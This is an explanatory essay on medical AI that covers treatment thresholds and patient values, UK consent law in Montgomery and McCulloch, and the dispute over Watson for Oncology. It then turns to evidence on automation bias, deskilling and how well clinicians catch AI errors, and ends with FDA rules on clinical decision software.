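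Values also determine whether a test is worth running. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two further thresholds for a doctor who could order a test before deciding on treatment. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the upper one. A test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result could change what the doctor does. A book from the National Academies Press describes a patient whose probability of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. Many physicians would skip the test because they would do the same thing after either result.

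Suppose a forecasting program would change the estimated chance of benefit from 30% to either 45% or 15%. The woman should have surgery in both cases and the man in neither, so the program wouldn't change either decision, however accurate it is. For a third patient, who should have surgery only if the chance of benefit is above 30%, the result would determine whether to operate.

### What patients say their sight is worth

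The ratings of 9 and 1 are invented, but researchers have asked real patients for something similar. In *Preference values for visual states in patients planning to undergo cataract surgery*, Bass, Wills and colleagues (1997) asked 47 patients to rate their sight before the operation on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (excellent health). The average was 0.68. The ratings correlated more strongly with problems in daily life, especially feelings of depression and trouble interacting with people, than with visual acuity in either eye or in both together. The study was small, and everyone in it had already agreed to surgery. Still, it is evidence against using the letter chart as a stand-in for B, as a referral rule based on acuity does.

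The benefit of cataract surgery to a patient can also change while the lens stays the same. A surgeon quoted in EyeWorld's *Considerations for proceeding with cataract surgery* noticed that during the COVID-19 pandemic, patients who were staying at home and driving less were less aware of their poor sight until they had to drive at night again. Photographs of the lens taken in 2020 and a year later might have looked much the same.

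Differences in values can be large enough to reverse a treatment decision. Djulbegovic and colleagues worked through the case of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, for people who have already had one. In a trial, 7.1% of patients on placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% of those on the drug, a reduction of about 81%. The drug also caused bleeding in an extra 4.8% of patients. For someone who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking if the risk of another clot without it is above

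0.048 ÷ 0.812 = 5.9%

Some patients, however, would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers their threshold for taking the drug to about 0.3%. Whether a person with a 3% risk should take it therefore depends on their values, even though the trial data are the same either way.

The formula averages over outcomes, but a man with one seeing eye may refuse to risk that eye even if the average outcome is good. Djulbegovic and colleagues acknowledge that patients and physicians often violate the theory behind the formula, that other researchers have built versions around regret, and that few clinicians use any version at the bedside. They also think physicians probably each use a different threshold, which could explain part of the wide variation in medical practice. If so, patients' treatment already depended on somebody else's values before clinics began using AI.

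### Montgomery v Lanarkshire

UK law treats this as a wrong to the patient. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Women with diabetes tend to have large babies, and she had a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would be too wide to pass through her pelvis. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not tell her because she believed that the risk of grave harm to the baby was very small and that women told about the shoulder problem would ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he went 12 minutes with little or no oxygen. He has cerebral palsy.

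McLellan was right that grave harm was unlikely. In such births, the risk that a trapped umbilical cord will cause cerebral palsy or death is less than 0.1%. She would have offered a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kg, which was lower than her usual cut-off of 4.5 kg because the mother was small. Her estimate from the last scan was 3.9 kg, but this assumed a birth at 38 weeks. She had planned the birth for five days later, when the estimate would have been over 4 kg. She also did not allow for the scan's 10% margin of error, because doing so would have meant operating on nearly all women with diabetes.

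Montgomery had told McLellan more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. She was not offered the choice of a caesarean because the baby's estimated weight was 0.1 kg below a cut-off. A program with a preset operating point can apply a cut-off to every patient in a clinic and deny a choice to those who fall below it in the same way.

The Scottish courts had rejected her claim because a responsible body of medical opinion supported McLellan's silence. The Supreme Court overturned their decision. It held that a doctor uses professional skill to work out the possible treatments and their risks, but that discussing them with the patient is a separate role and not purely medical, because the patient is entitled to decide which risks to run, possibly for non-medical reasons. The doctor must take reasonable care to make her aware of any material risk and of reasonable alternatives.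 A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

The judges added that whether a risk is material depends not only on percentages but also on what the harm would do to the patient's life, how much the benefits matter to her and what the alternatives are. These considerations resemble those behind B and H, though the court gave no formula. In EyeWorld's *Standards for a one-eyed cataract surgery candidate*, a surgeon notes that infection or a detached retina can follow cataract surgery even when the technique is perfect. That small risk matters far more to the man with one seeing eye than to someone with two.

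Consent in this sense requires a conversation, because the doctor has to learn what matters to the patient and check that she has understood. The Supreme Court said that giving her technical information she can't follow, or routinely collecting her signature, is not enough. The trial judge had held that a general worry did not oblige the doctor to explain the risks, because Montgomery had not asked about specific ones. Under the Supreme Court's ruling, the doctor has to raise the risks even if the patient doesn't know to ask about them. A chatbot that gives perfect answers, but only to the questions patients type, would leave someone like Montgomery uninformed of those risks, as she was in 1999.

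There are exceptions. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, respect a patient's wish not to hear about the risks, or withhold information that would seriously damage the patient's health. None of these exceptions applies merely because the doctor expects the patient to choose badly.

### The dispute over Watson for Oncology

In the late 2010s, bioethicists argued over whether software would exclude patients from this conversation. Their example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which oncologists at a New York cancer center had trained to rank cancer treatments. After a doctor checked the details the program had extracted from a patient's record, it listed treatments in green (recommended), amber (worth considering) or red (not recommended), with links to published studies.

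Rosalind McDougall, writing in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, objected that Watson's ranking put survival first. Some patients with terminal cancer want every possible month, while others would give up some time to avoid another round of chemotherapy, but Watson gave both the same list. Worse, in her view, nothing on the screen alerted the doctor or patient that the order depended on a value, so the computer could seem to have worked out the right answer. She wanted "value-flexible" systems that would let each patient's values shape the ranking from the start, because she didn't think it was enough for patients to react to the list afterwards.

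Di Nucci's *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* made three replies to McDougall. The first was that Watson used machine learning and was not really AI, but a fixed ranking raises the same problem under either name. The second was that McDougall had drawn a general conclusion from one version of one product. Di Nucci argued that software can handle far more information about a person than a doctor can, and is better placed than "overworked oncologists" to take individual wishes into account. The third was that Watson only advised. Respect for autonomy requires involving patients in the decision, but not in gathering the evidence for it.

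The distinction between advice and decision holds only for some outputs. "Surgery has a 30% chance of relieving your glare" is advice to which the driver and the reader can each apply their own threshold. "Surgery recommended" or a green label already contains a threshold. A patient can reject the recommendation, but nobody has shown her the value it rests on. Di Nucci's reply is therefore a much better defense of a program that reports probabilities than of Watson.

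He also pointed out that McDougall's complaint applies to doctors, since they present patients with ranked options too. That seems right, and *Montgomery* is a good example. But a doctor's bias affects her own patients, while a ranking built into software affects everyone who uses it, and a second opinion from another clinic with the same software will repeat that ranking.

McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, answered that she had never predicted a catastrophe and saw opportunities in such systems as well as risks. By then, she and Di Nucci agreed on much, including that software could take a patient's values into account. But Di Nucci ended by worrying that mixing the patient's point of view into the calculation could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the software is good at including that point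 of view. One possible solution is for the program to report only the chance of each outcome, and for the patient's ratings to be added in a separate step that everyone can see. *Two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* starts from a similar division, between the clinician's estimate of the probability of disease and the patient's own valuation of their current health.

### A program that asks

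If the patient's values are missing, a program could ask for them. It could base its question on the threshold: "Out of 100 operations like yours, how many would have to succeed before you would want one?" The night driver might answer 10 and the reader 50. The program could first explain the complications in the patient's own language, repeat anything unclear and give her a week to think, which a surgeon with a full clinic rarely has time to do.

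This objection is serious for anybody who thinks values require a human doctor. The Supreme Court heard the argument that a normal appointment is too short to discuss every risk. It replied that the law has to oblige even hurried doctors, and those less skilled at talking to patients, to pause and have the discussion. But a legal duty does not make an appointment longer, and McLellan kept quiet because she knew what her patients would choose, not because she lacked time or skill. A program that always explained the risk would have served Montgomery better.

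A program that asks patients what they want must also weigh their answers sensibly. GPT-4o had questionnaires recording the Shanghai patients' preferences when it chose artificial lenses for them, but it still chose far worse than the surgeons did. Newer models may do better.

The answers may also depend on what the patient has heard. Optometric Management's *What influences patients' fear of cataract surgery* reported that patients with better vision feared the operation more. The researchers could not tell whether those with poorer vision had decided that the benefits outweighed the risks because of their provider's advice or their own reading. If advice changes how people see the operation, the wording of a questionnaire partly produces the threshold it is meant to record. "Three in ten patients improve" and "seven in ten patients get nothing from it" describe the same operation, and a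 funder who wanted fewer operations would have a reason to prefer the second. Doctors can slant a discussion too, but a funder can set the wording for a whole region.

Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, proposed a way to test such systems. They noted that researchers already evaluate patient decision aids, such as leaflets that set out the options, by value-congruence, which is how well patients' choices match what they say matters to them. Researchers could randomly assign cataract patients either to see only a surgeon or to use a program first and then see the surgeon. Before patients decided whether to have surgery, an interviewer who did not know their group would record what they wanted from it. If 80% of choices matched in the program group and 65% in the other, the program would have helped patients act on their own values, whether or not more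 of them had surgery.

Patients in such a trial would have to be interviewed before they used the program, because it could change what they said they wanted. But a patient who changed her mind after learning about halos in a good discussion would then count as a mismatch. Asking patients a few months later whether they regretted their choice would help to distinguish informed changes of mind from real mismatches.

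### Asking for reasons

Another argument for leaving the decision with a clinician is that a patient deserves reasons she can understand, which a neural network with millions of parameters can't supply. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (Sparrow and Hatherley, 2019) frames the underlying problem as how much weight we should give machines' advice in medical decisions.

There is a good case for valuing accuracy over explanation. Doctors used general anesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, and patients were right to accept them because the drugs had a good track record. An ophthalmologist who recognizes a dense cataract at a glance can't describe every step in her perception. On this view, a program with proven accuracy in patients like the one being treated deserves more trust than a less accurate one that provides explanations.

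It is hard to know whether a new patient is similar enough to past patients for a program's record to apply. The Moorfields program had a good record on one make of scanner, but that record did not show that it would fail on another. Its tissue maps showed why it failed, and such an explanation is valuable because a clinician can check it against the scan.

Many explanations are harder to check. A common tool colors the parts of a photograph that most affected the score. If it highlights the lens, the clinician learns that the program used the lens, but the program would have done so for most wrong answers as well as for a correct one. A language model's written reasons can make a bad recommendation harder to reject by making it sound well argued, as GPT-4o's lens choices showed.

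The law requires a different kind of reason. In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court said that a doctor should explain why she considers one option medically preferable, after making sure the patient knows the considerations for and against each. A patient can use that explanation without knowing anything about optics or networks. If the Guangzhou cataract program recommends "follow-up" to the night driver, a map of its weights is no help to her. Knowing that the program has no information about glare would help, because she could then explain that she came about glare. A clinic can tell her this in a printed leaflet, without a clinician present.

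### Which options are on the list

*Montgomery* did not settle who decides what counts as a reasonable alternative. The UK Supreme Court answered that question in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Neil McCulloch went into hospital twice with chest pains. His cardiologist did not discuss anti-inflammatory drugs with him, because he was not in pain when she saw him and there was no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. He died the day after he went home the second time. His family argued that the court should decide which treatments were reasonable enough to mention.

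The court held that a doctor need not tell a patient about a treatment she considers unreasonable if a responsible body of medical opinion supports her, even if other responsible doctors would have offered it. She must tell the patient about every option she does consider reasonable, including no treatment if that is one of them. The court rejected a wider duty because it feared that doctors would have to describe treatments they thought wrong, and that this would confuse patients more than it helped them.

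The family's lawyers replied that a judgement of what is clinically suitable already contains a value judgement, with which the patient may disagree. That argument applies equally to software. If a surgeon never mentions an operation because a patient who drives at night can still read 6/12, the surgeon has in effect made the decision for her. The court accepted some of that risk so that doctors could justify the options they list.

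The clinician's best claim to a part in the decision comes from drawing up the list, examining the patient and noticing what the notes leave out. That claim rests on skill, so it would weaken if a program came to do these things better. Part of it would survive, because somebody has to be willing to operate. In *Montgomery*, Lady Hale agreed with the other judges and added that a patient cannot force a doctor to offer treatment the doctor considers futile or inappropriate.

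The arguments from values and consent support only the patient's right to decide. They count against a doctor who decides for her as much as against a program that does. If the night driver had already worked out with a chatbot that she would accept any chance above 10%, the surgeon should still check the 30% figure and make sure she understood the risks, and he could refuse to operate. But he would be no better placed than the chatbot to tell her that her threshold should be 50%.

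## Checking whether a reviewing clinician catches the errors

The surgeon is supposed to protect the patient from the program's mistakes, as well as talk to her. The usual safety argument for keeping a clinician involved is that the program will sometimes be wrong and a trained person will notice. Researchers can test this by counting how many of the program's errors the clinician corrects and how many of its correct answers the clinician wrongly changes.

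### When review reduces errors

Let e be the share of patients for whom the system is wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and o the share of the system's correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review removes e × c errors per patient and adds (1 − e) × o, so it helps only if

e × c > (1 − e) × o

Suppose a system assesses 1,000 patients and gets 60 wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors leaves 30. If the same reviewer also overturns 5% of the 940 correct answers, that adds 47 new errors, and the total rises from 60 to 77. Review reduces the total only if this reviewer overturns fewer than 30 of the 940 correct answers, or about 3.2%.

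That is a strict limit for work on which competent doctors often disagree, and it gets stricter as systems improve. If a better system makes 10 errors in 1,000 and the reviewer still catches half of them, o has to stay below 0.5%. A reviewer who made a clinic's first system safer could therefore make a more accurate replacement less safe, even if the reviewer's catch rate and o stayed the same.

With only two possible answers, such as "refer" and "do not refer", the condition is met when more than half of the reviewer's changes are right. In the example, 30 were right and 47 were wrong. A clinic can check whether the condition is met without knowing e, c or o, by finding out what happened to the patients whose recommendations the reviewer changed.

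The formula counts all errors equally, which a cataract service would not want to do. In the younger population described earlier, the program flagged 116 of 1,000 people, 98 of them wrongly. A reviewer with the same rates (c = 50%, o = 5%) who checked only those 116 would spare 49 people an unnecessary journey and miss about one of the 18 real cataracts. The program cleared the other 884 people, two of whom had a significant cataract. If the reviewer checked them too, we would expect one more cataract found and 44 more people sent to the hospital unnecessarily. Reviewing flagged patients seems worthwhile, but reviewing cleared patients is worthwhile only if finding one cataract justifies 44 unnecessary journeys.

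### Radiologists shown wrong readings

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own judgement or the evidence should have corrected it, and it lowers c. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), measured it in 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

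| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column gives c, and o is 100% minus the column before it. On average, the very experienced readers corrected between five and six of the 12 wrong suggestions and overturned about five of the 28 right ones, so they ended with almost as many errors as the supposed AI. The inexperienced readers corrected two or three wrong suggestions and overturned about six right ones, ending with about 15 errors. Some of these errors would not have changed a patient's care, since neighbouring BI-RADS categories can lead to the same next step.

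In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. Radiologists may take more care with real patients, but rare errors may be harder to catch. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it is so reliable. The laboratory figures for c could therefore be too low or too high.

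In a smaller experiment, described in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience seems to have protected the readers better here than in the mammography experiment, though 30 readings per group is not many.

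Clinicians can also be misled when a program flags nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may differ in a clinic. Still, the result suggests a risk for the cataract service, where a doctor may check photographs less carefully because a program has cleared them.

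People seem to defer to human advice much as they do to AI advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns of the opposite failure, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good information because it came from a machine. This can raise o, so a clinic that trains its staff to distrust the program could make more errors overall even if the staff catch more of the program's mistakes.

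### Doctors given faulty chatbot advice

Training in how chatbots fail did not prevent automation bias in a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

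Doctors with the unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the faulty advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice, so they understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group was right in only about 62% of the cases with faulty advice.

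Even so, 62% is well above what the radiologists managed when their suggestions were wrong. One reason may be that the doctors didn't have to look at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT. They could also use their usual references, while a radiologist has little except the image to check a suggestion against.

The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether doctors with faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone. It also had no group of untrained doctors. The course may have helped, but doctors who took it still left many errors uncorrected.

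*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested the effect of warnings on 72 physicians with AI training. They worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

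This is encouraging because a hospital could add such a warning to many systems at little cost. But the trial doesn't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light, which was itself AI output. Other models may easily spot an error that a researcher has planted in ChatGPT's answer, but be much worse at spotting ChatGPT's own errors if they learned from similar text and tend to make the same ones. The traffic light would then show green for a wrong answer, and doctors might trust that answer even more.

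### When a person and an AI system do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It was the largest test before generative AI became common of whether a person and a computer together do better than either alone, as many people assume.

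People working with AI did better than people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.64, a medium to large gain. But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewing clinician does.

The average combines gains and losses, and the difference matters for the safety argument. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite as an example one research team that used the same procedure for different tasks.

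| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was wrong 27% of the time in both tasks. In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors, since the combined error rate fell to 10%. In the hotel review task, they introduced more errors than they removed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, a clinician's review is most reliable where the clinician is better than the program, and a clinic has the least reason to use the program there.

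Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the underlying figures may be wrong.

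Neither analysis shows that a particular clinic should drop its reviewers. Results varied widely between experiments, and many participants were students or paid online workers. In a clinic, the reviewer may also have information that the program lacks, such as the night driver's complaint of glare. The evidence is strongest against reviews in which the clinician has only the image that the program analyzed.

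### Whether reviewers lose the skill

Someone who rarely reads an image without AI may get worse at it, and so less able to catch errors when reviewing. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centers in Poland. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centers began using AI detection.

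Sánchez reports that the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the team adjusted for other differences it had measured.

Sánchez mainly criticizes the study for comparing two periods without randomization. Something else may have changed between them, such as the season or the mix of patients. For example, once AI was available, doctors may have had particular reasons for doing some colonoscopies without it. The study lasted only a few months in one country, so it can't show whether the drop was permanent. It also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were just less attentive when the AI was off.

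A prospective trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill after endoscopists used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

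| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's rise with AI was statistically significant. Its figure for the last phase is uncertain because three of its seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. The group was also gaining experience throughout the trial, which could hide a loss of skill. The experienced doctors' results are more certain, but the AI had not helped them, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

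The two studies also measured different situations. In Norway, the doctors no longer had the AI in the last phase. In Poland, they were still using it for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. That would mean the loss of skill isn't permanent, but it wouldn't help a clinic that uses AI every day and relies on its doctors to notice when the program is wrong.

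Trainees may never learn to work without the tool. The small amount of evidence on this is favorable. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI-assisted training improved endoscopists' later colonoscopies, but the study included only six endoscopists.

### The dispute over the clinician in the loop

*Clinician in the loop*, published by Toro-Tobon and colleagues in *The BMJ* in May 2026, argues that clinician review is a flawed safeguard. It opens with an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid lump by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the warning, the patient may receive needless and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed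 cancer diagnosis if the tool was right.

Accepting the tool's answer and overriding it both have downsides, but the doctor personally bears more of them when she overrides it. A busy doctor may therefore accept an answer she doubts. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. They argue that this recommendation relies on the fragile assumption that clinicians can care for patients while also reliably finding errors in complex systems, and that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

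A few weeks later, Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly argued in *Who's really in the loop?* (*The Lancet*, 2026) that lack of time, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval, which reassures people without protecting them.

One defence of human review is that it gives better results than either fully automated AI or clinicians alone. Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion in *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a narrative review. But they did not pool any results, and they excluded studies of AI without human involvement, which makes it hard to show that human review beats full automation. The two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues did pool results, and those results suggest the opposite.

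Trials in real patients are stronger evidence for combining clinicians with AI. In Sweden's MASAI trial, radiologists with AI support found more breast cancers than radiologists working in the standard way, and Sánchez describes a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In colonoscopy, the doctor can check a spot the AI marks immediately by looking at it. That may explain why AI helps more there than in diagnosis from a written case, where checking an answer takes much the same reasoning as producing one. These trials compared clinicians with and without AI, so they show that AI can improve clinicians' work but don't show whether clinicians catch its mistakes.

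Medical Protection, an organization that supports doctors facing legal claims, accepts that a clinician may become the "weak link" as AI systems improve. It still defends human oversight for now because the systems are fragile and opaque, may have learned from biased data, and cannot fully understand a patient's values and preferences. The need to understand those values is a good reason for a clinician to talk to the patient, but it doesn't require rechecking every photograph.

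A better reason for review is that a model's accuracy can drop sharply when its inputs change. When the Moorfields model first received scans from an unfamiliar machine, it was wrong for 46.6% of patients. At that error rate, a reviewer who corrects half of the errors improves overall accuracy even if they also overturn up to 44% of the correct answers. So a reviewer who usually does slightly more harm than good may still prevent a great deal of harm when a new scanner arrives.

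Clinician review protects patients only if someone notices when the AI fails, and past experience is not reassuring. Sánchez recounts how hundreds of US hospitals used a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen those alerts one patient at a time, which made the error rate hard to detect.

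A clinician's approval is weak evidence of safety, as the critics say, but removing the clinician would not necessarily be safer. Whether it would be depends on e, c and o in the clinic concerned, and most clinics have measured none of them.

### Ways of arranging the review

Clinicians could record their own judgement before they see the program's. This prevents the program from influencing their first assessment and leaves a record of every disagreement. But it takes more time, because the clinician has to assess every patient in full.

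In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors diagnosed cases of rare blood diseases, then saw a language model's output and answered again. When the output was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse. An unchanged answer may mean that the doctor ignored bad advice, so only the answers that got worse are evidence against diagnosing first. Showing the doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The rheumatologists in the ALLIANCE trial also gave a first diagnosis before using the certified software. Neither study compared doctors who judged first with doctors who saw the AI's answer first, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

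A clinic could instead have clinicians review only the cases where the system's confidence score is low or two systems give different results. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients in the first example have low confidence scores, and 40 of the 60 errors are among them. The same reviewer now looks at only those 200.

| | No review | Review of all 1,000 | Review of the 200 doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
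| Errors corrected | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Correct answers overturned | 0 | 47 | 8 |
| Errors at the end | 60 | 77 | 48 |

The reviewer is no better than before, but now reduces the number of errors and does a fifth of the work. This depends on the system being unsure in the cases it is likely to get wrong. The system now decides alone for the other 800 people, so its 20 confident errors reach patients unchecked.

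The evidence for splitting the work this way is promising but limited. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. In those experiments, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the difference could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

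Showing the system's confidence to someone who still reviews every case is a weaker measure. Dratsch recommended it in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, along with teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The 2024 analysis found that showing confidence or explanations had no significant effect. The traffic-light trial had a better result, perhaps because its ratings came from other models.

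A clinic could use sample audits to estimate e, c and o. Every month, it would choose some patients at random, including some whom the program cleared, and have a specialist examine them without seeing the program's answer or the reviewer's. These audits protect few patients directly, but they could have exposed the sepsis program's failure much earlier. To measure an error rate of 6% to within about two percentage points, the clinic would need around 540 patients. Estimating c is harder still, because the clinic can use only the roughly 32 patients for whom the program was wrong.

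A clinic can get around that shortage by planting test cases. It adds stored cases with known answers to the reviewer's list, gives some of them a deliberately wrong recommendation, and counts how many of those the reviewer corrects. The mammography experiment and the Pakistani trial used much the same method outside the clinic, which shows that it can measure automation bias. Those studies did not test whether planting cases in daily work makes reviewers more careful. If a reviewer corrects 10 of 20 planted errors, the reviewer's true correction rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%, so a clinic would have to pool results over months or across staff. Too many planted errors could also make reviewers distrust the program and start overturning correct answers.

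Regular practice without the tool would address the loss of skill. For example, clinicians could read one session in ten unaided while the clinic tracks their accuracy. Sánchez proposes audits of unaided skill but says that researchers still need to test whether such audits improve safety. The Norwegian trial gives some hope that skill survives or comes back. But the inexperienced endoscopists in that trial found fewer polyps without AI, so unaided practice may harm patients. Practising on stored images would be safer where the task allows it.

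### Signs that review has become a formality

The number of recommendations that reviewers change is easy to count and, combined with an audit of the program's errors, can show whether reviewers are missing many of them. If an audit finds that a program is wrong for 60 patients in 1,000 and the reviewers changed only four recommendations, they corrected at most four of the 60 errors. Without the audit, the same four changes could mean that the program is nearly perfect. Sánchez proposes that hospitals monitor how often clinicians disagree with or override AI, but notes that no prospective study has yet shown that this works as a safety indicator.

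A clinic can also look at how reviewers spend their time. A doctor who takes four seconds over every photograph, whether it is clear or hazy, is probably approving the program's answer without examining the eye. Other warning signs are that the doctor changes the program's answers less often toward the end of long sessions, or gives the same written reasons for every patient.

Sometimes the job makes real review impossible, however careful the clinician is. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. An ophthalmologist who gets the list of cleared patients after they have gone home, and has no appointments to offer them, has no practical way to intervene even if she spots every missed cataract.

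## Who must decide in law, and who pays for a mistake

An ophthalmologist who sees a program's errors too late to act on them may still be held responsible for them. Yet few rules on medical AI explicitly require a clinician to decide. Most regulate the software or divide liability for mistakes on the assumption that a clinician will decide.

### Software that a clinician can check

US federal law treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016, Congress exempted some of the software that helps clinicians decide. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

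- It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory test or sensor.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations.
- Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

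A program that reads photographs of the eye fails the first condition, so it remains a device however carefully an ophthalmologist checks its answers.

In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on January 29, FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against, for example, a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed diagnosis for the radiologist to revise. It does intend to enforce them if the program produces the findings by analyzing the image.

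Two programs could therefore give the 74-year-old night driver the same recommendation under different rules. One reads a photograph of her lens and is a device. The other, a language model that reads the optometrist's notes on her cloudy lens, acuity and trouble with glare, might not be regulated. The FDA gives a similar example of software that uses a patient's history and documented findings to choose a single course of care for chronic low back pain, such as referral to a spine surgeon.

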